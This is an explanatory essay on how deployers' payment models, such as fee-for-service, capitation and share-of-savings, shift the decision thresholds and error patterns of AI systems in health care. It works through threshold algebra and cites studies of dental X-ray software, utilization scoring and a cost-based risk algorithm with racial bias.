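# How a deployer's revenue model shapes the errors of its AI systems

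## How can the way an AI system is paid for decide which mistakes it makes?

Hospitals, insurers, banks and other organisations use AI systems to help make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to pay for a treatment or freeze a bank card. All of these systems sometimes act when they shouldn't and sometimes fail to act when they should. These two kinds of mistake rarely cost the organisation the same amount of money, so the way it earns its income may affect which mistakes its systems make, even if nobody intends this. Health care is the best place to study this because doctors and insurers worked under very different payment rules for decades before AI arrived.

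Overjet's software, which marks decay and bone loss on dental X-rays, began as a tool to help insurers process dentists' claims and only later moved into dentists' offices, according to MIT News' *Taking the guesswork out of dental care with artificial intelligence*. A dentist typically earns money by placing a crown, while an insurer saves money by refusing to pay for one. Suppose a model estimates from an X-ray that a tooth has a 60 percent chance of needing a crown. Even if both accept this estimate, the dentist has a financial reason to treat it as high enough to justify the crown, and the insurer has a financial reason to treat it as too low.

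Overjet advertises its results to both insurers and dentists. Its case studies include *How a Large Commercial Insurer Saved $45 Million with AI* and an account of how Quest Dental raised its crown production by 19 percent. Neither figure is evidence of error, since the insurer may have stopped paying for unnecessary crowns and Quest's dentists may have found decay that they used to miss. Still, the company expects insurers to like lower spending and dentists to like more treatment.

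Overjet's *The Role of AI in Dentistry* (2025) presents AI as an objective standard that insurers and dentists can both accept. Wardah Inam, who co-founded the company, became interested in dentistry after several dentists looked at her teeth and proposed different treatments. A common reading of the X-ray should reduce that kind of disagreement. But a dentist can treat one cavity with a filling, a crown, a root canal or a bridge, so two people who agree about the X-ray can still disagree about the treatment, and money can influence that judgement.

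### Two kinds of mistake

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into yes and no. Most first give each case a score, and someone then picks a decision threshold, which here is the estimated probability of need above which the system approves treatment. With a lower threshold, the system approves treatment for more people who need it but also for more who don't, and a higher threshold does the opposite. Moving the threshold can only trade one kind of mistake for the other, and reducing both takes a better model or better information.

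An over-provision error means giving, paying for or flagging something that was not warranted, and an under-provision error means withholding or missing something that was. Economists who study medical payment use similar terms. Acquatella, Chen and colleagues (2025) write of "overprovision", and Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen (2011), in *How payment systems affect physicians' provision behaviour*, write of "overserved" and "underserved" patients. The usual terms in machine learning are "false positive" and "false negative", but a false positive can be either kind of error. It leads to unneeded treatment when a dentist's software looks for decay, and to the refusal of needed treatment when an insurer's software looks for claims to refuse. "Over-provision" and "under-provision" keep their meaning whichever answer the programmer labelled as positive.

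Innolitics' *Overjet Caries Assist* summarises a study in which 28 US dentists read several hundred X-rays with and without Overjet's cavity detector. The software raised their sensitivity, the share of real decay they caught, from about 65 percent to about 79 percent. Their specificity, the share of sound teeth they correctly left alone, fell by 0.4 percent. On these figures, if 100 of 1,000 tooth surfaces had decay, dentists using the software would miss about 14 fewer decayed surfaces and raise about 4 more false alarms. That looks like a good exchange, and the study also found that overall accuracy improved. The dentists would still miss about 21 decayed surfaces, and someone has to decide how many more false alarms are worth accepting to find them.

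Published accuracy figures can hide how a system trades one kind of error for another. Dragonfly, sold by the Tennessee company Xsolis, continuously scores the strength of the medical case for a patient's hospital care. Hospitals and health plans often look at the same score for the same patient. Xsolis (2026) reported that more than 600 hospitals use Dragonfly and that over two-thirds of them share access with health plans. One decision at stake is whether a patient counts as an inpatient or as under "observation". AONL's *Doylestown Health uses technology to improve observation rates* explains that observation costs the payer less. Xsolis' *Peer-Reviewed Studies Across Major U.S. Health Systems Validate AI in Utilization Management* reports that the score is 86 percent accurate for inpatient designation "at a defined threshold".

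According to Becker's Hospital Review, the 86 percent is the share of patients marked as inpatients by the score who left hospital with inpatient status. If that final status was correct, the other 14 percent were over-provision errors. The figure does not cover patients who deserved inpatient status but scored too low, and a hospital and a health plan would care about those patients to very different degrees.

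### The stated purpose and the effective objective

The developer of an AI system builds it, and the deployer puts it to use and sets its thresholds and targets. One company can be both, but in the dental case Overjet is the developer, and the insurer and the dental practice are separate deployers. A deployer's revenue model is how its income depends on what the system decides. One developer's software can therefore operate under opposite revenue models at the same time.

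The nominal objective of a system is the purpose that people say it serves. An form from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, states that Overjet's cavity detector is meant to help dentists detect and outline decay on X-rays. An insurer that reviews claims would say its purpose is to pay for the care that its policies cover. The effective objective is the goal that best explains the choices a system makes once people have set its labels (the sample answers it learns from), thresholds and targets. An outsider can infer this goal from the system's decisions alone, and calling it a goal does not imply that the software wants anything.

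To see how the two come apart, take 100 teeth that all score 60 percent, and suppose the score is accurate, so that 60 of them need a crown and 40 do not. The practice has set its threshold at 40 percent. It recommends 100 crowns and makes 40 over-provision errors. The insurer has set its threshold at 80 percent. It refuses all 100 and makes 60 under-provision errors. The teeth and the model are identical, and nobody has misread a score. An observer who saw only the decisions would conclude that the practice treats a missed crown as the worse mistake and that the insurer treats an unnecessary crown as the worse one. (The exact threshold follows from how heavily the deployer weighs each mistake against the other.)

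Two honest managers could arrive at those thresholds. Suppose both start at 60 percent and review the setting every few months. At the practice, a patient whose decay the dentist missed comes back in pain, and everyone remembers it. A patient who gets an unnecessary crown goes home content, since no one will ever learn that the tooth would have been fine, and the practice has earned money from the crown. The manager lowers the threshold to reduce misses. At the insurer, unnecessary crowns appear in the accounts as spending, but the manager learns of a wrongly refused crown only if the patient appeals, which takes effort. That manager raises the threshold to reduce waste. Both managers corrected the mistakes they noticed, and the revenue model strongly influenced which ones they noticed.

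Some deployers surely act in bad faith, but the example shows that good faith is weak reassurance. Counting a system's mistakes is a better way to find out which ones it makes than asking the company about its intentions. To count them, someone whose income does not depend on the answer has to judge what each person really needed, and such judgements are expensive and often missing.

### Who pays whom

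Under fee-for-service, a doctor or hospital collects a payment for each service. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that compares economic policies, says that in theory, as long as the fee exceeds the cost, such a provider faces no financial penalty for delivering more care and gets no financial reward for restraint.

Capitation is a fixed payment per person per period, whatever care the person receives. The incentive to provide more services reverses, because each service adds to the provider's costs but not to its income. The OECD warns that providers may deliver less care than patients need, and may recruit healthy patients while avoiding sick ones. But it also notes that providers have to attract and keep patients, and bad care may drive them away.

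*Alternative Physician Payment Methods* defines a salary as payment for a period of time, regardless of how many services a doctor provides or how many people the doctor sees. The doctor's income therefore doesn't depend on any single decision, although a tired doctor may still prefer to do less. All of these arrangements are widely used. *Provider Payment Methods and Incentives* gives the examples of salaries for government doctors in India, a regulated fee schedule in Canada, and capitation for much of the income of office-based doctors in the Netherlands. Many contracts combine methods, for instance a fee for each service plus a monthly sum for each patient.

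Share-of-savings payment is less familiar and applies more to reviewers of care than to providers. The reviewer receives a percentage of the spending its refusals prevent.

Four American terms come up often in the research. Prior authorization is a requirement that the payer approve a service before the patient receives it. Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. In original Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service, through private contractors that process the claims. Medicaid covers people with low incomes, and the federal government and the states fund it together. States either pay providers directly or pay private plans a fixed sum per member. Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to original Medicare, in which the government pays a plan a monthly amount for each member and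 the plan pays for the care.

The monthly amount a Medicare Advantage plan receives does not depend on how much care a member uses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Advantage (MA)* (2026), the plan bears the loss if its members cost more than it receives and can generally keep the difference if they cost less. These plans cover 55 percent of eligible Medicare beneficiaries in 2026, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *10 key Medicare Advantage numbers to know in 2026* (2026).

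Risk adjustment raises a health plan's payment for members with more, or more serious, recorded diagnoses, so that plans have less reason to avoid them. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a 67-year-old woman with a past hip fracture, breast cancer and mild dementia. Each condition adds to a multiplier, which comes to 1.302 and raises the base payment from $1,200 to $1,562.40 a month. The dementia diagnosis accounts for $414 of the monthly payment.

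Original Medicare now has a share-of-savings scheme too. In January 2026 it began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Services Reduction (WISeR) Model, a six-year trial in six states in which companies use AI or similar technology to review requests and claims for selected services. Its stated aim is to ensure that these services are "clinically appropriate, evidence‑based, and consistent with Medicare" requirements, in official wording quoted in GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). The companies are paid a share of the spending they prevent.

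When a company reviews a claim after the service and rejects it, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, pays the company a percentage of what CMS would have paid for the service, adjusted for the company's accuracy and timeliness. According to GAO, CMS pays the older contractors that review Medicare claims based on what their reviews cost, so they earn no more for a refusal than for an approval.

### The prediction

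Together, these points lead to the testable claim that a system's errors lean toward whichever mistake makes its deployer more money, and that they shift toward the opposite mistake if that one becomes more profitable.

| Payment to the deployer | What one more "yes" does to its income | Predicted lean |
|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service | Adds a fee | Over-provision of care |
| Capitation | Adds a cost | Under-provision of care |
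| Salary, or payment for the cost of reviewing | Nothing | None from the payment itself |
| Share of savings | Forfeits a share of the price | Under-provision of care |
| Risk adjustment (the "yes" is a diagnosis) | Raises the monthly payment | Over-provision of diagnoses |

Suppose dental software in private practices finds too much decay. Payment could be the cause, but so could fear of lawsuits or training examples from unusually cautious dentists. If payment is the cause, the software should start finding too little decay when the practice moves to capitation, a fixed payment per patient. Under the other explanations, it should still find too much. The most informative comparisons therefore change the payment while keeping the patients and the decision the same. If the error rate didn't change, that would count against the payment explanation, provided the deployer had had time to adjust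 its settings.

The prediction is about which kind of error will be more common, not how much more common. If a deployer cares a great deal about patients or expects regulators to check its work, the bias might be too small to measure. A more accurate model would make fewer errors of both kinds, but that might not change which kind is more common.

The prediction also applies to each type of decision separately, not to a company as a whole. A Medicare Advantage plan makes more money when its members receive less care and when their records contain more diagnoses. If the claim is right, the same plan should run one system that approves too few scans and another that finds too many diseases in members' charts.

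## How does a payment rule move the point at which a system says yes?

If errors lean toward whichever mistake makes the deployer more money, how far they lean depends on the decision threshold. Simple algebra shows how a payment moves that threshold. The algebra was first used in medicine to advise when to treat a patient who might not be ill, and health economists later added payments to it.

### The patient's own threshold

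Take a doctor who has to decide whether to treat someone and can't get any more information. If the person needs the treatment, it does an amount of good B, compared with doing nothing. If the person doesn't need it, it does an amount of harm H, for instance through side effects. Call the probability of need p. On average, treatment then brings the patient pB of good and (1 − p)H of harm, and it is worth having when

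pB − (1 − p)H > 0

Collecting the terms in p gives p(B + H) > H, so the patient should have the treatment when p is above H/(B + H).

Suppose B is $900 and H is $100. (Dollar values for health are crude, but a comparison with income needs a common unit.) The threshold is 100/1,000, or 0.10, because at a 10 percent chance of need, the expected good and the expected harm are both $90. The threshold is low because failing to treat someone in need is nine times as bad as treating someone who isn't.

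This reasoning follows Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. They also considered a doctor who can order a test first and so needs two thresholds, one for testing and a higher one for treating without a test. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, credit Pauker and Kassirer with first deriving the basic formula in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1/(1 + B/H), which shows that only the ratio of benefit (B) to harm (H) matters.

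Machine learning has the same formula. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived it for classifiers that estimate probabilities, using the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a genuine one costs it $20 because that annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a genuine one earns 2 percent of it. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 4 percent. For a $10 payment, the threshold is about 40 percent. The calculation includes the bank's $20 loss from refusing a genuine payment but not the customer's loss, which may be far larger if the refusal strands them at a petrol station.

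Any system that turns scores into decisions has a threshold, even if nobody chose it. Elkan pointed out that standard learning methods, which aim for accuracy, implicitly set the threshold at 0.5. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes 0.5 as a common default and recommends choosing a threshold to suit the setting instead. Keeping the default is also a choice about which mistakes to make. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 would deny treatment to a patient with a 45 percent chance of needing it, even though treating such a patient does $350 more good than harm on average.

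The threshold model may not describe how doctors behave. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, few clinicians have used it, because its answers tend to look implausibly far from the thresholds doctors seem to apply in practice. A deployer's software, however, often stores its threshold as a number, which an auditor with access could look up.

### Adding the decision-maker's income

Payment affects the decision through the margin m, the decision-maker's revenue from one more treatment minus its cost of providing that treatment. How much the margin matters depends on the weight on patient benefit, α, which is the value the decision-maker places on a dollar of patient benefit relative to a dollar of its own income. At α = 0.5, the decision-maker would give up at most 50 cents of income to provide a dollar of patient benefit.

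The decision-maker may be a doctor or a company that sets a threshold. A company's α can reflect self-interest as well as sympathy. For example, a health plan that loses members when it refuses needed care has a business reason to give some weight to their benefit.

Whoever it is, the decision-maker treats when

α[pB − (1 − p)H] + m > 0

Dividing by α and collecting the terms in p, as before, gives the threshold

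p* = (H − m/α) / (B + H)

The payment appears only in the term m/α. A positive margin offsets part of the harm H, and a negative one adds to it. At α = 0.5, each dollar of margin offsets two dollars of harm to a patient who didn't need the treatment. The textbook chapter *Imperfect Agency and Non-expected Utility Models* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2022) analyses thresholds this way for doctors who count only a share of the patient's benefit and also want profit.

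Suppose the treatment costs $300 to deliver and α is 0.5. Under fee-for-service with a fee of $350, m is $50 and m/α is $100, which cancels H. The threshold falls to 0, so the decision-maker gains by treating anyone with any chance of need. Under capitation, one more treatment brings in no extra fee, so m is −$300 and m/α is −$600. The threshold rises to (100 + 600)/1,000, or 0.70.

A decision-maker who counted every dollar equally, whoever it belonged to, would treat when the patient's expected gain exceeded the $300 cost. This is true when p(B + H) > H + 300, which gives a threshold of 0.40. Economists would call this threshold socially efficient.

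A few patients show who falls between these numbers:

- At a 5 percent chance of need, treatment does the patient $50 more harm than good on average. The fee-for-service doctor treats anyway, because a $50 margin outweighs a $50 loss that counts for only half.
- At 25 percent, treatment does $150 of good on average and costs $300. The fee-for-service doctor treats and the capitated doctor refuses.
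- At 55 percent, it does $450 of good for the same $300. The capitated doctor counts only $225 of that good, and refuses.
- At 85 percent, it does $750 of good. Even at half weight this exceeds $300, so both doctors treat.

The next table applies each threshold to 1,000 patients whose chances of needing the treatment are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, so 500 of them turn out to need it.

| Rule | Margin per treatment | Threshold | Treated without need | In need but untreated |
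|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service | +$50 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Patient's interest only | $0 | 0.10 | 405 | 5 |
| Socially efficient | Counts the full cost at α = 1 | 0.40 | 180 | 80 |
| Capitation | −$300 | 0.70 | 45 | 245 |

For example, capitation leaves 700 patients untreated. Their average chance of need is 35 percent, so 245 of them needed the treatment. The efficient rule also produces 260 errors, and no threshold could remove them all because the scores aren't accurate enough. A count of errors therefore can't show that payment has biased a system without a comparison to the efficient row or another benchmark. Compared with the efficient rule, capitation adds 165 cases of untreated need and removes 135 unneeded treatments, and fee-for-service does the reverse on a larger scale.

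An outsider who knows B and H and observes the system's threshold can work out m/α, but not m and α separately. For example, a threshold of 0 could come from a deployer with a $50 margin that counts patients at half weight or from one with a $100 margin that counts them at full weight. Both have the same effective objective, in the sense used earlier. The outsider can find α by seeing how far the threshold moves when the payment changes. If the margin drops from $50 to −$300 and the threshold rises from 0 to 0.70, α must be 350/(0.70 × 1,000), or 0.5.

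### Too much compared with what?

For a patient with a 25 percent chance of needing the treatment, either decision can look like an error. If insurance covers the cost, the patient is better off with the treatment, so a refusal looks like under-provision. But the treatment uses $300 of resources to do $150 of good, so an approval looks like over-provision. The same conflict arises for every patient whose chance of need is between 10 and 40 percent, and better data won't settle which decision is the error.

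Which payment scheme looks worse depends on the benchmark. If we count only the health of the same 1,000 patients, the patient's own threshold produces $405,000 of benefit net of harm, fee-for-service $400,000 and capitation $225,000, so fee-for-service is close to the best result. If we also subtract the $300 cost of each treatment, the efficient threshold leaves $180,000, capitation $135,000 and fee-for-service $100,000, so fee-for-service comes last. The example is invented, and another treatment cost or mix of patients could easily change the results, but the ranking can reverse whenever treatment is expensive compared with the harm it does.

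Researchers have used both benchmarks, sometimes with the same words for them. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues call a patient "underserved" if the patient received less than the amount of care with the highest health benefit, regardless of cost. Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik (2026), in *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*, also write of a "patient optimum", but they subtract the cost of care from the health benefit, because patients as a group pay for care through taxes and premiums.

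A study of under-provision that ignores cost can show that payment changes care, but it takes further argument to show that the refusals were wasteful or selfish. At α = 1, the capitation formula gives (100 + 300)/1,000, which is the efficient 0.40. A capitated doctor who values patients' dollars as much as their own would therefore still refuse everyone between 0.10 and 0.40, and the study would count those patients as underserved.

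The right benchmark depends partly on what the patient was promised. An insurer that promises to cover all care expected to do more good than harm has committed to a threshold of 0.10, and it breaks that promise if it quietly applies 0.40, however efficient the result. But a public programme with a fixed budget has to refuse some care that would help a little to pay for care that would help more. A threshold of 0 or 0.70 seems hard to defend in either case.

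### Paying part of the cost

The weight α and a way of correcting for it come from Ellis and McGuire's *Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement* (1986). In 1983, Medicare began replacing reimbursement of hospitals' costs with a fixed payment for each admission, based on the patient's diagnosis group. A hospital paid this way can earn more by admitting more people, unlike a capitated plan. After a patient is admitted, however, the hospital's incentive resembles the one under capitation.

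In Ellis and McGuire's model, a doctor chooses how many services to order, giving the patient's benefit a weight of α relative to the hospital's profit. Each further service helps the patient less than the one before. Under pure cost reimbursement, the hospital's profit is always zero, so the doctor keeps ordering until the next service would not help the patient. If payment exceeds cost, the doctor may go past that point. Under a fixed sum, the doctor stops when α times the benefit of the next service equals its cost. The efficient stopping point is where the benefit itself equals the cost, so a fixed sum leads to the efficient number of services only when α = 1, a case they call the perfect agent. The threshold formula applies the same logic to a queue of patients instead of a series of services for one patient.

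Ellis and McGuire thought that α most likely lay between 0 and 1, partly because hospitals had bargaining power over doctors. They proposed that the payer combine a smaller fixed sum with reimbursement of a share r of the cost. The doctor then weighs α times the benefit against (1 − r) times the cost. If the payer sets r equal to 1 − α, the doctor gives benefit and cost equal weight and stops at the efficient point.

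In the example, α is 0.5, so the payer should reimburse half the cost, or $150 of the $300. The margin is then −$150, m/α is −$300, and the threshold is (100 + 300)/1,000 = 0.40. The doctor still counts only half of the patient's benefit, but now bears only half of the cost. Experiments with mixed payment can test whether real doctors respond this way.

They also proposed a test for whether a cut in services has gone too far. The cut should match what fully informed patients would choose if they lost their insurance and had to pay the cost themselves. In the example, such a patient would pay $300 for the treatment whenever the chance of needing it was above 40 percent. One objection is that what people would pay depends on their wealth, so the test works better as a way of thinking about value than as a guide to what poor patients should receive.

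The same ratio of margin to weight appears in Fooken and colleagues' model of how many paid professional reviews a policymaker requires when AI is in clinical use. A review might be a radiologist's report on an X-ray that software has already read. If providers earn a margin on each review and can influence the rule, the policymaker requires more reviews than is best for patients. The excess grows with the margin and shrinks as the policymaker puts more weight on patients. Under a fixed payment per case, a review takes up the professional's time and earns no fee, so provider influence pushes the requirement below what is best for patients. The model uses illustrative numbers and does not estimate the size of the effect, but it shows that payment could distort the human check on an AI system as well as the system's own threshold.

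### Nobody knows α in advance

The remedy requires the payer to know α, and the 0.5 in the example is illustrative. Godager and Wiesen (2011), in *Profit or Patients' Health Benefit*, estimated α from the choices of medical students who played doctors in the laboratory experiment by Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues. Most students gave patients' health a positive weight, but the weights varied widely. The health policy blog The Incidental Economist quotes their finding that 26 percent valued their own profit above the patient's benefit, which corresponds to an α below 1. So the doctor in the example would be in the minority, at least among students playing for modest sums.

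Huang, Li and Basu used a similar measure of altruism in an experiment with 267 US physicians and matched the results to records of drug company payments and prescriptions. After receiving payments, only the non-altruistic doctors prescribed more of the promoted drugs. The term m/α predicts this, since the same margin moves the threshold further when α is small. The non-altruistic doctors also received $1,775 a year more from the companies, so the payments were hardly random and the comparison is more suggestive than conclusive.

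If α varies, a single reimbursement rate can't suit every doctor. With $150 of the $300 reimbursed, a doctor with an α of 1 would have a threshold of 0.25 and treat too many patients by the efficient standard, while one with an α of 0.3 would have a threshold of 0.60 and treat too few. Gaynor, Mehta and Richards-Shubik (2023), in *Optimal Contracting with Altruistic Agents*, studied this problem with Medicare claims for a dialysis drug, where providers differ in both altruism and costs and the government can observe neither. They estimated that the best contracts would eliminate medically excessive doses and bring gains of about $300 million a year. The working-paper version rejects any contract with a constant rate per unit, and the rate in its best contract changes with the amount of treatment.

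The payer also can't rely on doctors to report how altruistic they are, because their answers affect their pay. *Incentivizing Physicians' Diagnostic Effort and Testing with Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (Bardey, De Donder and Leroux, 2026) models this problem. In the model, when altruism is hidden, the payer's best option is to offer every doctor the same contract, based on average altruism. Less altruistic doctors then put less effort into diagnosis than would be ideal, and more altruistic doctors put in more.

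The payment rule may also change who makes the decisions. Ellis and McGuire expected hospitals on fixed payments to compete for doctors with a low α, meaning those who give little weight to patients' benefit relative to the hospital's profit. They doubted that competition for patients would prevent this, because a reputation for generous care attracts patients who are expensive to treat as readily as those who are cheap to treat. A deployer choosing between two AI products, or two settings of one product, could face the same pressure.

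At α = 0 the remedy stops working because only the sign of m matters. The decision-maker treats everyone if m is positive and no one if it is negative. Partial reimbursement still leaves a loss on each treatment, so no one is treated. In the example, decisions reach these extremes well before α falls to zero. Under full capitation, treating a patient who certainly needs it is worth 900α to a decision-maker who must pay $300, so the answer is always no when α is below one-third. Under fee-for-service with a $50 margin, the answer is yes for everyone with any chance of need when α is 0.5 or lower. Elkan made the general point that if one answer is at least as good for the decision-maker whatever the truth is, it is optimal always to give that answer.

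*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* describes a common check in which a model must do better than both treating all patients and treating none. A deployer that treats everyone or no one has no use for the model's predictions, since they can't change its decisions. Lawsuits and minimum standards probably keep most deployers from doing either.

### What a more accurate model changes

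The threshold depends only on B, H, m and α, so making the model more accurate does not change it. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) draws on a similar established result, that a decision-maker's best threshold depends on the costs of the possible outcomes and not on how scores are distributed across the population.

Accuracy changes how many patients have scores near the threshold. Suppose a better model assigns 400 of the 1,000 patients a 5 percent chance of need and another 400 a 95 percent chance, and leaves the remaining 200 spread evenly as before. The number of patients between 0.40 and 0.70, whom the efficient rule would treat and capitation would not, falls from 300 to 60. Capitation now leaves 69 patients in need untreated instead of 245, and the efficient rule would have treated only 33 of those 69. The threshold is still 0.70, and the remaining errors still lean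 toward undertreatment.

The better model makes no difference under fee-for-service. At a threshold of 0, the doctor treats all 1,000 patients with either model, including 500 who don't need it. If the margin were $60 instead of $50, the threshold would be below 0, and the doctor would gain even by treating people whom a perfect model classified as healthy. So a better model can reduce the harm from a distorted threshold, but only if scores can fall on either side of that threshold.

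Some evidence from doctors fits the idea of a disputed middle. In a 1990 article quoted by Healthcare Economist (2007), Hillman argued that most physicians act in the patient's interest when the decision is clear-cut, and that financial incentives may matter most when it isn't. Huang and colleagues found that altruistic and non-altruistic doctors differed most in classes of drugs that can easily substitute for one another, where a doctor can choose the more profitable drug with little harm to the patient.

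Separating the model from the threshold assumes that the model's scores are accurate probabilities. Dominitz and Manski show that if a prediction model is correct, one person can build it and another can choose the threshold later with no loss. If the model is wrong, the threshold that would be best for true probabilities may be a poor choice for its scores, and it is sometimes better to choose the model and threshold together. A deployer whose model exaggerates risk therefore has a legitimate reason to move the threshold away from the textbook value, but an outsider who sees only the threshold might mistake that correction for greed. Comparing the scores with what patients actually needed would help distinguish the two.

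Payment can also affect accuracy. Using a model where patients may come back for further treatment, Jelovac (2001), in *Physicians' payment contracts, treatment decisions and diagnosis accuracy*, found that making doctors bear part of the cost of care can encourage them to diagnose more carefully. But Adida and Dai (2024) note that payers rarely account for diagnostic accuracy, because it is hard to tell whether a diagnosis was right. A doctor who spends an extra twenty minutes raising the chance of a correct diagnosis from 50 to 90 percent may therefore earn nothing for the extra work.

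## Where does revenue enter an AI system built for another purpose?

A system can favour its deployer's income even if the deployer does not adjust the threshold. Before anyone sets a threshold, a developer chooses what the model predicts and how heavily each mistake counts during training. Later, managers decide which cases a person checks, how to compare new versions, what to expect of staff and which records to use for retraining. Income can influence all of these choices, including several that look purely technical.

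### The outcome the model predicts

A model learns from labels taken from records of past cases. No database contains "need for care", so developers substitute something that is recorded. In American health care they often use cost, because insurers record every bill.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that a large academic hospital used to find patients for a programme offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex illnesses. The algorithm predicted patients' total medical spending for the next year from one year's insurance claims, without using race. The researchers compared its scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

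The score predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients, but it did not measure illness equally well. At the 97th percentile of risk, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to poverty, distrust and discrimination as likely reasons. Because of this cost gap, a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score, and errors that left patients with too little care fell disproportionately on Black patients.

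To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used patients' actual health that year, which nobody could have known in advance, so a real system would probably achieve a smaller increase.

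These patients were all covered by contracts that, according to Government Technology, pass financial risk for the cost and quality of care to doctors and hospitals. A hospital with such a contract gains if it can keep expensive patients out of the emergency room, so it has a reason to look for them. But the study did not compare hospitals under different contracts, so it can't show that payment led anyone to choose the cost label. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies also used similar algorithms, and cost is convenient to measure. A hospital interested only in savings might have done better to predict avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays, because the programme mainly works to prevent these.

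The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table shows the share of each outcome found among the patients each model ranked in the top 3 percent.

| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
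| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed its findings. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost, without changing the inputs or the training method, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

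New York's regulators told Optum, the company behind the algorithm, to stop using it or provide evidence against the study, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Omar recounts in *Unabashed Bias* that the manufacturer defended the algorithm's accuracy for its original purpose and called on hospitals to make sure underserved patients received effective care. This defence has some merit, because the developer had built an accurate predictor of cost and its customers used it to measure need, but it also allows the developer and its customers to blame each other.

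AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces the wording of a later US rule that bans discrimination through such tools. According to a letter from HHS, the US health department, users must also make reasonable efforts to identify the risk of discrimination when a tool's inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other traits. This duty would probably have covered the hospital's algorithm, which used age and sex. But the duty focuses on inputs, and the problem was in the outcome. A court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025, but the rest remains in force, according to the Federal Register (2026).

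Researchers have also made biased labels easier to detect. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method on the same problem and could identify the least biased of the three labels from the records of 1,024 patients. Cost prediction is still common. *Predicting high-cost healthcare users* (2026) developed such models in Norway and suggested they could guide population health management there.

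### The weights in the loss function

During training, a program repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Developers can make one kind of mistake add more to the loss than another. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it seems natural to give missed cases 99 times the weight.

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that this can backfire. They argue that training has to teach a model which features of an X-ray separate sick patients from healthy ones, and also shape how it chooses an answer given what it has learned. A 99-to-1 weight pushes the choice in the right direction but can weaken the learning.

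Their formula shows why. Suppose the X-ray gives a patient a probability q of having pneumonia. The prediction that minimises the weighted loss is then

99q / (99q + 1 − q)

The best prediction is 92 percent for a patient with a 10 percent chance of pneumonia and 99 percent for a patient with a 50 percent chance. Because these predictions are almost the same, learning to tell the two patients apart would reduce the loss very little, so training puts little pressure on the model to do so. If all the weight were on one kind of mistake, the model would have nothing to learn, because it could give everyone the same answer.

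The alternative is to train the model without weights and apply the formula to its predictions afterwards. Autor and colleagues compared the two methods on chest X-rays, running each five times. They judged both by the weighted loss, which should have favoured the model trained on it. For pneumonia, the average loss was 0.805 with weighted training and 0.749 with the later adjustment, about 7 percent lower. For three other chest conditions, the loss was 1 to 6 percent lower with the later adjustment. On the researchers' measure, the final classifications improved by about 6 percent for pneumonia but did not change for two of the other conditions.

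Developers still have reason to consider the consequences of mistakes during training, because weighted training did better than unweighted training when nobody adjusted the predictions afterwards. Earlier studies found little difference between the methods for models with only two possible answers, whereas the X-ray models had to distinguish many conditions. A system that only approves or refuses may therefore lose little information.

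The formula works the same way whatever the reason for the weights. Autor and colleagues note that an engineer's preferences could come from the doctors who use a system, the hospital that buys it or the software company that employs the engineer. An insurer that made a wrongly approved treatment count 99 times as much as a wrong refusal could end up with a model that is worse at distinguishing treatments that should be approved from those that should be refused. They did not test a preference based on revenue, but their result suggests that building one into training can make a model worse at distinguishing cases as well as biased, so that some patients would suffer errors that even the insurer did not want.

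Damage done in training is also harder to repair. A regulator can order an insurer to change a threshold, but a new threshold can't supply information the model never learned. A deployer that understands this has a business reason to keep its preferences out of training and put them in the threshold.

### Cut-offs, reviews and staff targets

In the previous section's example, a decision-maker chose a threshold by weighing benefit, harm and income. The hospital in Obermeyer and colleagues' study set its threshold by percentile instead, and its programme was expensive to run. When the number of places is fixed, the budget determines the threshold. If the hospital halved the places, the cut-off would rise and more patients in need would miss out, even if no one had changed their mind about which mistakes were worse.

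The hospital also referred patients who scored above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who could enrol them. If a sick patient scored lower, perhaps because of low past spending, the system never prompted a doctor to consider them.

Doctors' reviews corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of enrolled patients. That share would have been 18.3 percent if patients had been picked at random from each score band, and 26.9 percent if those with the worst predicted health in each band had been picked.

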